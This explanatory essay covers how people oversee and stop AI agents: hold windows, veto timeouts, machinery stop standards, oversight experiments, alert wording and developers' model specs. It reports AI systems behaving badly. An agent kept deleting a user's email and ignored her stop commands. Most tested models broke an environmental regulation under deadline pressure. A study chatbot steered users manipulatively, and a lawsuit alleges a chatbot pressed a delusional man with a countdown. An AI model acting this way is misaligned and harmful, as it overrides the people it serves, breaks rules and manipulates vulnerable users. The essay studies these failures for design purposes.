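The number of actions an agent completes before it halts is its speed multiplied by the time a person needs to stop it. An agent that takes 5 actions a second completes 200 if the person needs 40 seconds. Those 40 seconds might be 10 to notice the problem, 5 to decide, 20 to reach the computer, and 5 for the signal to arrive and take effect. A stop button on the person's phone might cut the 20 seconds to 2, but the agent would still complete 110 actions.

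A hold can do much better. Suppose the mail system keeps every deletion pending for 60 seconds before making it final. If the agent takes r actions a second, the person needs t seconds and the hold lasts h seconds, the number of final deletions is:

r × (t − h), or zero if h is at least t

The person who needs 40 seconds now prevents all 200 deletions from becoming final. A person who needs 90 seconds loses the first 150 and saves the other 300. The stop control has to cancel the pending deletions as well as halt the agent, or they will all become final within the next minute.

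A sixty-second hold would have been too short for Yue. Her first and last messages were two to four minutes apart, and she still had to run to the computer. A company should time its staff in an unannounced drill and base the hold on the slowest response.

A hold also delays correct actions. This hardly matters for deleted emails, and a trash folder that empties after a month is in effect a very long hold. But if the retailer's assistant has to wait a minute before blocking an intruder's account, the intruder can keep copying for another minute. The company could let easily reversible actions, such as the block, take effect immediately and apply the hold to deletions.

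Counting actions can understate the danger, because a single command can delete an entire inbox. The retailer could instead cap the damage directly, for example by letting the agent delete no more than 20 emails until someone approves the next batch. That limit would hold however fast the agent ran and however long the person took to respond. Stock exchanges do something similar when they automatically halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

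### When silence counts as consent

A hold that expires is a kind of veto window, since the change becomes final unless somebody objects. It protects people who are watching, but it only postpones the damage for someone who is asleep or on a plane.

Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of seeing a message in time to answer it. When she does, she catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones, as in the earlier example. Under an approval prompt, a wrong action goes ahead only if she sees the request and approves it by mistake. Under a veto window, it also goes ahead if she doesn't see the message in time. The results below are in thousands of dollars, leave out the cost of delay, and are based on the same 30% rate of false alarms. Wiping the servers by mistake loses 1,000 instead of 100 because there is no backup.

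| | Approval prompt | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action goes ahead | 20% | 70% |
| Right action goes ahead | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| Average result, disconnecting the system | 60.5 | 115.5 |
| Average result, wiping the servers | 6.5 | −73.5 |

The veto window is much better for disconnecting the system, since half of the real attacks would otherwise continue while she slept, but much worse for wiping the servers. The difference comes entirely from unanswered messages, so the company's choice depends on what it would want the assistant to do if nobody had looked at the alarm. By these figures, it should let the assistant disconnect the system after a countdown but never wipe the servers that way. It could also have the assistant take a holding action if nobody answers, blocking the suspect account when the countdown ends and continuing to ask about the rest.

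In the cases she missed, the system treats her absence as consent when the countdown ends. The company's records should therefore distinguish approval, refusal and no answer, or investigators may later blame someone who was asleep.

If the countdown starts when the assistant sends a message, it may run out before anyone reads the message. It would be fairer to start the countdown when someone opens the message, and to call a colleague if nobody does. The company still has to decide what happens if the colleague doesn't answer. Just before acting, the assistant should also confirm that the veto channel works, because an intruder could block vetoes by disabling the company's email.

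Approval prompts usually treat silence as a refusal. OpenClaw, for example, denies an approval request that times out. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives an example in which approval covers one exact action and lasts 15 minutes, after which the software rejects the action. The expiry matters because conditions change. If the manager approves a disconnection at 2:00 and a fault delays it until 2:40, the attack may already have ended. Similarly, OpenClaw refuses to run a script that has changed since a person approved it.

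### What the standards for machines require

Engineers settled many of these questions for factory machines long ago. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop should work on most machines, whatever their energy source. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016) covers machines' electrical equipment and divides stops into three categories, which wenglor's *Stop Category* summarises.

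| Category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency? | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Yes | Forcibly killing every process |
| 1 | The machine reaches a safe state, then power goes off | Yes | Finishing or reversing the current step, then shutting down |
| 2 | The machine stops but keeps its power | No | Pausing the agent with its access intact |

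The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks of the particular machine. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual of an industrial robot, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the arm for about a second before the power goes off. If the power were cut immediately, the motors could not control how the arm stops. Software involves a similar choice. All Things How, a site of computing instructions, advises against forcibly killing OpenClaw unless it is truly stuck, because that can leave its files in an inconsistent state. Yue's method was close to category 0, which was reasonable because the agent was trashing more email every second and she had no gentler control that worked.

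An emergency stop must also override every other function in every operating mode, a rule restated in the manual of the motor maker JVL. OpenClaw's handling of Yue's messages would have broken this rule, because the cleanup took precedence over her commands to stop. European law also requires some high-risk AI systems to have a stop function.

Under the standards, the main protection is a machine that can't easily hurt anyone, for instance because a guard keeps hands away from the blade. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the red stop button as a backup that must be dependable and available wherever someone might need it. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the guard is a limit on its access. A company that gives an agent full access and relies on a stop button lacks that protection.

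When a saw loses power, its blade soon stops and the danger ends, but an AI agent acts through other computers that keep running after it halts. Killing the agent doesn't cancel a payment it has told a bank to make or a deletion it has scheduled for midnight. A stop control for software therefore has to withdraw the agent's access and cancel its outstanding requests, though some companies that have received those requests may refuse to cancel them.

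Stopping is also less reliably safe for an AI agent than for a machine. A stopped saw can't cut anyone, but a security assistant that stops halfway through blocking an intruder leaves the intruder inside. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. An agent that can do all its damage with one command is similar, because the command finishes before anyone can press the button.

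Damage done by software is often easier to undo than an injury caused by a machine. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the British standards body's summary of ISO 13850, the standard doesn't cover functions such as reversing a machine's motion, and no reversal could restore a crushed hand. A company can often restore a deleted file or reopen a closed connection if it kept a copy and a record before the agent began.

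## Do forced delays, warnings and extra steps help?

A stop control helps only after a wrong action has begun. The retailer could also try to make its manager think harder before she approves an action. For example, it could grey out the "disconnect" button for thirty seconds, or ask her what she thinks is happening before showing her the assistant's advice. Measures like these have helped people reject wrong advice in some experiments but not in others, and they take time even when the advice is right.

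### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they see or accept advice. A delay, a required first answer or a request for reasons can do this. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the method began in fields such as medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor may take a "diagnostic time-out" to reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it.

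Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forced delays and extra steps with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong on a quarter of the questions. In some designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to wait 30 seconds, answer on their own first, or click a button to see the suggestion.

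When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under forcing. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient on those questions from 8% to 27%. But people without the AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. For the totals to be this close, forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and the five-point drop could be chance. If the drop is real, forcing is worthwhile only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong, or when wrong advice does unusual harm. For forcing to be worthwhile with an AI that is wrong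 5% of the time, an error caused by bad advice would have to do about five times as much harm as an error made by ignoring good advice.

People also gave their worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The stricter measure also required people to find the best substitute. On that measure, when the advice was wrong, forcing raised correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though chance could explain the smaller rise. The two groups gained about equally when they only had to find the ingredient.

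### What a delay does by itself

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell from the meal experiment whether thirty seconds of waiting would be enough. Buçinca and her colleagues took the idea of waiting from earlier research on slow algorithms. In a series of experiments with simple visual tasks, Park (2020, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*) found that when the algorithm responded slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Interviews suggested that people had often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing how they and the algorithm made estimates.

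Someone looking at a picture of a meal can use a thirty-second delay to form an opinion, but the manager can't do much while the button is grey unless the logs are open beside it.

The message on the screen during the wait could matter too. Participants in the meal experiment were told that the AI was processing the image, which might suggest it was working hard on the answer. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who take slowness as a sign of quality may trust a slow system too much. The evidence for this is mixed. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users gave chatbot answers no detectable extra credit for a longer wait, and that long waits made them less likely to ask anything further. A company that adds a delay would still do well to label its purpose, for example "time to check the logs".

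### Physicians and a failing AI

Requiring physicians to answer before seeing an AI's verdict gave no protection in a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the trial, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half saw the AI's verdict before answering, while the other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer.

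Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the detection rate. The detection rate was 65% among physicians who saw the advice first and 52% in the forcing group.

The forcing group's first answers hadn't become measurably less accurate. These physicians had often judged the recording correctly, then abandoned their answer when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the trial, before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

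The trial is weaker evidence that forcing does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point gap in the last block could by itself be chance, although the difference in how the two groups changed over the four blocks was statistically significant. Over the whole trial the groups did about equally well, which suggests that the forcing group was slightly ahead earlier. A real fault would also probably be more intermittent than the one in the last block, where the AI was wrong every time and the experimenters had paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something had broken.

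Still, a first answer might not help, because the physician learns only that she and the AI disagree, not which of them is right. The procedure also gave her no feedback afterwards. If she believes the AI is right 96% of the time and knows she is often wrong, it is sensible for her to defer to it. Her mistake is believing the 96% figure, which is hard for her to correct when she sees one patient at a time. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers watch for such failures, since they can track a system's results over many patients.

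In the first block, when the AI worked well, the physicians also scored lower than it would have alone (81% versus 90%).

### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

A warning takes less effort than a forcing step, because the person only has to read it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether a tissue sample was diseased by judging whether it contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of colours. Participants then judged another 25 samples without the AI.

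In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, instead used a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Warning | With AI: no warning → warning | After the AI was off: no warning → warning |
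|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% are wrong" | 29% → 13% | 19% → 7% |
| 2 | General | 30% → 17% | 28% → 14% |
| 3 | General | 35% → 32% | 24% → 15% |

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but the same wording had almost no effect in the third while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still protected people once the AI was off, because the warned group then did not make significantly more errors than people who had never had AI advice. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly at that stage, so the protection is uncertain.

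A third group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same fact stated positively. This group made errors on 20% of the misleading samples, a rate between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either. The experiment therefore supports telling people about errors more strongly than it supports any particular wording.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in each group with AI said they had noticed it make mistakes, and their average guess at its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed many of its wrong recommendations, which they could not identify from the error rate alone.

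### A warning that arrives with the advice

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that pointed to a particular message. The study's 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to steer them at ten fixed points. At one, it praised a hotel warmly and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence. When a separate program monitoring the conversation detected steering, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and displayed a question about the message. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing.

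People took the steered option 71.7% of the time with no warnings, 53.7% with the dismissible warning and 63.0% with the warning that required a reply. Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no warning. Requiring a reply showed no added benefit, but the two warning groups had only 30 people each and didn't differ significantly from each other, so the results don't establish that it did harm.

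Two more groups read a briefing about manipulation before they started, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Both took the steered option about 60% of the time, which wasn't a significant improvement either.

These percentages aren't detection rates, because following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake. At some of the ten points, it only paid a compliment and made a suggestion that may have been good. The hotel choice is a clearer case, as half of the people without warnings chose the more expensive, worse-rated hotel, compared with only 13% of those with the dismissible warning. But nobody was spending real money, and people might have compared prices more carefully if they had been.

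Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a steering message. The dismissible warning changed what people chose without making them more likely to report manipulation. That is convenient for designers but slightly worrying, because a badly made warning could presumably push people away from good advice without their noticing.

### Why the results differ

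The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. The experiments above differed in at least the first two, so any explanation of their results is post hoc, though some differences look more important than others.

One factor is whether the person could find the error. In the tissue experiments, people without AI misjudged only 4% of the samples that misled people who had it, so almost everyone was able to judge them. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient about half the time. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) describe two of their own studies in which people often relied on advice sensibly for easy decisions but followed it far too readily for hard ones. But being able to find the error isn't enough,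 because the warned participants in the third tissue experiment still got 32% of those easy samples wrong.

It also seems to matter whether the extra step gives the person new information. The physicians could replay the same recording as often as they liked, but doing so never showed them who was right. In the Paris task, people could click to see the hotels' real ratings and prices, and the warning identified the message to doubt. The puzzle experiment described earlier fits this explanation, since people can check a puzzle by working through it again. Hurried people in that experiment accepted faulty advice less often if they had answered first. By contrast, nobody can look up whether a psychiatric patient will become violent, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on such judgments.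 They also cite five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

The frequency of the interruptions may explain some of the rest. The figures in *AI Watchdog* imply about 13 warnings in 28 chatbot messages, several of them false alarms. The forcing group had to type something every time, although the program accepted any text, even "ok". Repeated warnings lose their effect as people get used to them, though changing their appearance slows this down. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and connects this with alert fatigue among physicians. But frequency can't explain everything, because people in the meal experiment met a forcing step on a dozen questions in a row and still benefited.

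### Designing a review step

Some of the choices open to the retailer have experiments behind them, and others rest on reasoning alone.

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show the evidence beside the advice | Tested with airline pilots |
| Attach warnings to the doubtful message | Tested in one chatbot experiment |
| Ask for a first answer | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Review whole plans instead of single steps | Partly supported by rejection rates |
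| Keep friction for irreversible actions | Reasoned |
| Make accepting and refusing equally easy | Reasoned |

Showing evidence beside the advice is the best-supported approach for a decision like the manager's. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment on diversions, in which pilots must choose another airport to land at. One design recommended an airport. Another gathered the relevant information about nearby airports in a table, kept it up to date and highlighted possible problems. Pilots with the table relied less on wrong advice and took about as long to decide. They decided faster when they had both the table and the recommendation. Pilots in a related study had said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly but didn't want to review every recommendation it made, and a good table removes much of the work of reviewing.

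For the payment alert, the screen could show how much data is leaving the network, where it is going and when the nightly backup runs. The manager can then see in seconds if the data is going to the company's own backup server at the scheduled time. The figures should come straight from the network's monitoring tools, because a summary written by the assistant could repeat the assistant's mistake, though this precaution is based on reasoning and has not been tested.

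The more often friction appears, the more time it takes. The developer who gets 200 approval prompts a day would spend almost three hours a week waiting if each prompt had a ten-second delay. If only four of the 200 actions are irreversible, the company could leave the rest to automated checks and require two minutes of her attention for each of the four, which would take 40 minutes a week. She would also have less reason to see the delay as a nuisance and click through it. This approach depends on the software classifying actions correctly, because she would not review a permanent deletion that it labeled "routine".

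No experiment above compares friction on irreversible actions with friction on all actions. The nearest evidence comes from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

Reviewing a plan replaces many small interruptions with one larger decision. Judging by rejection rates, users of coding agents read plans more closely than single commands, but they might still miss a dangerous step. Reasoning suggests two precautions: the plan would need to list its irreversible steps separately, and the software would have to ask for approval again if the agent departed from the plan.

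Some evidence supports having people write the plan themselves. Zhang and Reicherts compared two AI tools for choosing investments. One recommended funds, and the other asked people to describe their own plan and then commented on it. People who wrote a plan first had slightly better diversified investments and made fewer trades, but the recommendations gave participants more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred. When feedback came too late, people had already decided what to do and found the feedback hard to take in.

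Equal effort means that the design makes neither answer easier to give. If the manager has to write a justification to reject an alarm but can accept it with one tap, she will accept it when she is tired. If she had to give a reason only when she accepted, she would reject more alarms and leave the payment system connected during some real attacks. When either choice could cause serious losses, the two buttons should be the same size and need the same number of taps, and both answers should require the same short note or none. The developer's agent could offer a safer alternative along with its original request, so that she doesn't have to find one herself when she refuses a command.

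A company may well want to make refusing easier than approving when the assistant is about to wipe a server with no backup, because wrongly approving the wipe would do much more damage than wrongly refusing it. The company should make that choice separately for each action, using its own estimates of the losses.

Any of these steps can do more harm than good when there is a real deadline. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could hinder them when they had enough. So requiring people to answer first may suit a purchase that can wait until Monday better than an intrusion in progress. If the intruder is copying cards, the assistant could temporarily block the suspect account, then ask the manager for her own reading of the logs.

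The retailer could test its review step by running drills on a copy of the payment system, mixing false alarms with realistic attacks. Some managers would get the extra step and others a plain prompt. The retailer should count the false alarms each group catches, the real ones it rejects and the minutes it takes. A step that doubles the share of false alarms caught may still do more harm than good if managers also start rejecting one real alarm in five.

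## How should an AI give urgent advice?

Every review step gives the manager more to do. The retailer could also require the assistant, which has already read the logs she would have to check, to put the important parts in its message. Companies that train AI models publish documents on how the models should behave, and these set some limits on urgent advice.

### What developers ask of their models

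*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, allows Claude to try to change someone's mind with evidence and argument, and to appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude may not manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency. It should also be sceptical when someone invokes urgency or special authority to get an action approved. Anthropic asks for particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

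Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude should therefore look for ways to get an answer that waste less time. For example, it can send a question and meanwhile continue with work that someone can reverse, which is close to a holding action.

Anthropic generally puts human oversight ahead of its other aims for Claude, even ethics, when they conflict. If a person with proper authority tells Claude to stop, Claude may disagree but shouldn't undermine the instruction. The robot in the off-switch game defers only while it is unsure what the human wants. Anthropic asks Claude to defer even when it is sure, because faulty training could have produced that confidence.

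OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five values is helping people make their own decisions. The version published a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) told models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts.

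For urgent actions, the most relevant rule in the Model Spec concerns side effects. OpenAI added it in September 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Under this rule, models should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as they can. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version lowers it from a root-level rule, which nobody could override in a conversation, to a user-level rule, which the user can explicitly set aside. He regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

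A frightened manager at two in the morning might tell the assistant to do whatever it takes, and the assistant could reasonably treat that as permission for side effects she hasn't thought about. A limit on the assistant's access would still hold, because she can't waive it with an instruction.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how the new Model Spec handles limits that a user has agreed to. In one example, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for booking a business trip to London. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user. If a $4,200 fare were about to expire, the model would have to ask before buying it. In another example, a user lets the model pay a supplier's regular bills below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop a payment if there is a problem with the supplier's bank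 details. This is sensible because a thief could send an urgent note with a new account number.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The case of an expiring fare is fairly easy, since the user loses little by missing it. A security assistant has a much harder choice when card details are leaving the network and it can't reach its manager, and the retailer has to decide in advance what the assistant should do then.

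Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026), the models must not resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or make it harder for a person to pause, redirect, cancel or end a task. They also must not restart a finished task without new authorisation. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that neither the company deploying a model nor its users can override these requirements. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule.

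InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario that checks whether a model halts a file transfer without deciding on its own to reverse the completed steps. Stopping this way suits a person who wants to inspect the half-finished work before choosing what to do with it, but it suits the payment system less well because a half-finished disconnection isn't safe. The assistant would have to tell the manager immediately how far it had got and offer to reverse the steps, or the retailer would have to authorise the reversal beforehand.

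All three documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Microsoft hadn't trained any model on its draft when the draft was published, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. A company that buys an assistant still has to test how it behaves and decide what its alerts should contain.

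### The same alert, written twice

The assistant's original alert might look like this:

> CRITICAL! PAYMENT SYSTEM UNDER ATTACK. DISCONNECT NOW!

Here is a version that the manager could check:

> Recommendation: disconnect the payment system. Someone may be stealing card details.
>
> Since 1:48, one staff account has copied 30,000 of our 80,000 card records to an unfamiliar address. At this rate it will finish at 2:20. Live figures from the network monitor: [link]
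>
> Each minute of waiting exposes about 2,500 more cards. Disconnecting stops all sales until you reconnect.
>
> Three of the last ten alarms like this were false. The nightly backup caused all three. Backup schedule and address: [link]
>
> Blocking the account should stop the copying while you check. You can unblock it with one tap.
>
> If nobody answers by 2:05, the assistant will block the account and phone your colleague. It will not disconnect the payment system without approval.
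>
> [Disconnect] [Block the account only] [Not yet] [Leave everything running]

The second message gives a deadline and its source. At 2:00, 50,000 records remain, and at 2,500 a minute, copying them will take another 20 minutes. Unlike "now," this deadline gives the manager something to check. She can open the live figures to see whether the number of copied records is still rising. She can also see that 2:20 is a projection, which will change if the intruder speeds up.

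The message describes the harm from waiting as a number of exposed cards. If she needs four minutes to compare the address with the backup schedule, she can expect another 10,000 cards to be exposed if the attack is real. The message also mentions the sales she would lose by disconnecting. An alert that listed only the stolen cards could be accurate and still push her towards disconnecting by leaving out the lost sales.

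The message gives the assistant's record instead of a confidence figure such as "90% certain". Such a figure means little unless about nine in ten of the alarms the assistant rates at 90% turn out to be real. The raw counts also show how little evidence there is. With three false alarms in ten, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Under the earlier figures, the manager should check first if more than about a quarter of alarms are false, and ten alarms are too few to establish whether that is the case. The known cause of the false alarms helps her more, because she can look for it tonight.

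The holding action gives her something useful to do before she decides. If the retailer trusts the assistant to block accounts by itself, the assistant should do so at once instead of waiting until 2:05, and then report it. By the time she reads the report, her decision may no longer be urgent.

The assistant also needs to tell her accurately what the software will do if she doesn't answer. If the retailer has authorised the assistant to disconnect the system at 2:05, the message must say so. The message shouldn't include a countdown if nothing will happen at 2:05.

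Finally, the message gives her a way to refuse. She can choose "not yet" or "leave everything running" with one tap, just as she can choose "disconnect". The assistant should then accept her answer. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people who are making a mistake but letting them make it. For the retailer, this could mean that the assistant raises the matter again only when it has something new to report, such as a second account that has started copying. If it repeated the same alert every minute, she would eventually agree just to get some sleep.

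The longer message takes roughly half a minute to read, and about 1,250 more cards could leave the network in that time. The short alert takes two seconds, but the manager then has to find all this information herself or act without it. Putting the recommendation first lets a manager who already knows about the attack skip the rest. None of the experiments described so far tested a message with all these parts. The closest was the diversion experiment, in which pilots got the relevant facts in a table.

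### Could calm wording hide real danger?

A manager who wakes at 2 a.m. to a calmly worded warning might assume the problem can wait until morning. An assistant that understates the danger can do as much damage as one that exaggerates it, because disconnecting during a real attack was worth $200,000 in the earlier example.

However, an honest message can be alarming. A manager who reads "Someone is stealing your customers' card details" should feel alarmed if it is true. Anthropic's rule on emotional appeals allows this, and the company also objects to answers that hedge everything. Microsoft's tests, as InfoCom describes them, check that a model doesn't give false reassurance. Playing down a real attack would fail under either approach.

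The retailer can also use a loud ring on the manager's phone just to wake her, and then give her the facts in text. The ring has to be rare, because she would learn to sleep through it if it also announced a certificate that expires on Friday. The retailer could reserve it for alarms with a deadline within the next hour and a possible loss above a fixed amount, and then count how many of those alarms were false.

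Some dangers leave no time to read a full message. If a warehouse robot detects that a shelf is about to fall on someone, it should say "step back" and explain afterwards. The person loses almost nothing by obeying a false alarm, but a few seconds of reading could be fatal. The full message suits decisions where the person has at least a few minutes and a wrong action would do serious harm.

An AI can warn the manager strongly without pressuring her if it gives her a reason she can check. It is pressuring her if it tries to stop her from looking for a reason, even if its wording is no more forceful.

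| Strong warning with evidence | Pressure in place of evidence |
|---|---|
| "The copying will finish at 2:20. Here is the live count." | "You have two minutes." |
| "Waiting ten minutes would expose about 25,000 more cards." | "You will be to blame for this breach." |
| "Check the backup address first. That takes about a minute." | "There is no time to check." |

One way to test an alert is to delete the capitals, exclamation marks and frightening adjectives and see what remains. This reduces the first version of the payment alert to an unsupported claim and an order, but removes almost nothing from the second. Anthropic's constitution suggests another test by treating it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An assistant could openly say that its countdown shows when the copying will finish, but not that the countdown is there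 to keep the manager from opening the logs.

These tests don't catch everything, because evidence can mislead too. The assistant could report 30,000 copied records, a suspicious address and a precise deadline, but leave out that the nightly backup looks the same. A message full of figures may be more dangerous than one written in capitals, because it looks as though somebody has already checked it. The assistant therefore has to include the most likely innocent explanation.

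### A countdown in a private conversation

Unlike the manager, someone who talks to a chatbot alone may have no colleagues, no logs and no company that chose the assistant. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini contributed to the death of his adult son. According to the complaint, the chatbot reinforced the man's delusions and pressed him with a series of missions and a countdown. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also said that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that its models aren't perfect.

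The complaint is one side's account, and both sides' statements could be accurate, because a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline in one message and return to the missions in the next. If that happened, the number of referrals would be a poor measure of how safe the conversation was. A better measure would be whether the chatbot ended the story and the countdown after the first sign of danger.

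If the allegations are true, the countdown had no source outside the conversation and nothing would have been lost by letting it run out, but the man was in no position to notice this. A manager who doubts an alert can ask where its deadline comes from, but a person in a delusion may trust the chatbot more than anyone who could correct it. An honest urgent message protects only people who are able to check it. When someone has lost that ability, the AI itself has to drop the urgency and the story behind it, and direct the person to other people who can help.

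Other developers have written rules for this situation. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusions and mania, asking its models to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. It also added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally dependent. Under Microsoft's draft, its models should discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment. These rules don't apply to Google or its models, and a model that has such a rule may still fail to follow it through weeks of conversation.

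### When the AI is the one in a hurry

Urgency can also lead an AI to break rules it would otherwise follow. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company, where each model had to choose one of five suppliers. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the two suppliers with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others and took seven or eight days to deliver instead of two or three. The experimenters varied the regulation's wording, what they told the models about fines, and how employees pressed for an exception.

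In one setting, the experimenters told the models that the regulation existed and that the company would probably escape a small fine, but did not explicitly order them to follow the regulation. When an employee then cited an urgent deadline, ten of the twelve models never chose a certified supplier, and the other two did so at most 9% of the time. The experimenters also tried adding a strict instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked. The table shows how often eight of the models chose a certified supplier.

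| Model | No deadline | Urgent deadline | Urgent deadline and strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | At least 84% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | At least 84% | 9% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 0% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 0% | 12% |

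The headline 9% figure exaggerates the effect of urgency on some models. Grok and Gemini rarely followed the regulation in this setting even without a deadline, so they had little room to get worse. The change in Qwen and GPT-OSS is much more striking because they generally followed the regulation until there was a deadline. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 25 trials, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 84% to zero.

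The strict instruction restored Qwen completely but hardly helped several other models. A company can't assume that one firm sentence in the assistant's instructions will work under a deadline. It has to test that sentence with the model it plans to use, and again when it changes models.

The deadline also created a conflict, because the certified suppliers were slower. If a company needs supplies in three days and every certified supplier takes a week, no purchase satisfies both the deadline and the regulation. The assistant should report this and ask someone with authority to decide. But Okamoto and colleagues left out trials in which the model named no supplier, so a model got no credit for referring the decision to a person. These excluded trials made up at most 12.7% of any model's trials across the whole study. The results show that the models usually put the deadline ahead of the regulation,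 but not how many would have asked for help if the system had offered that option.

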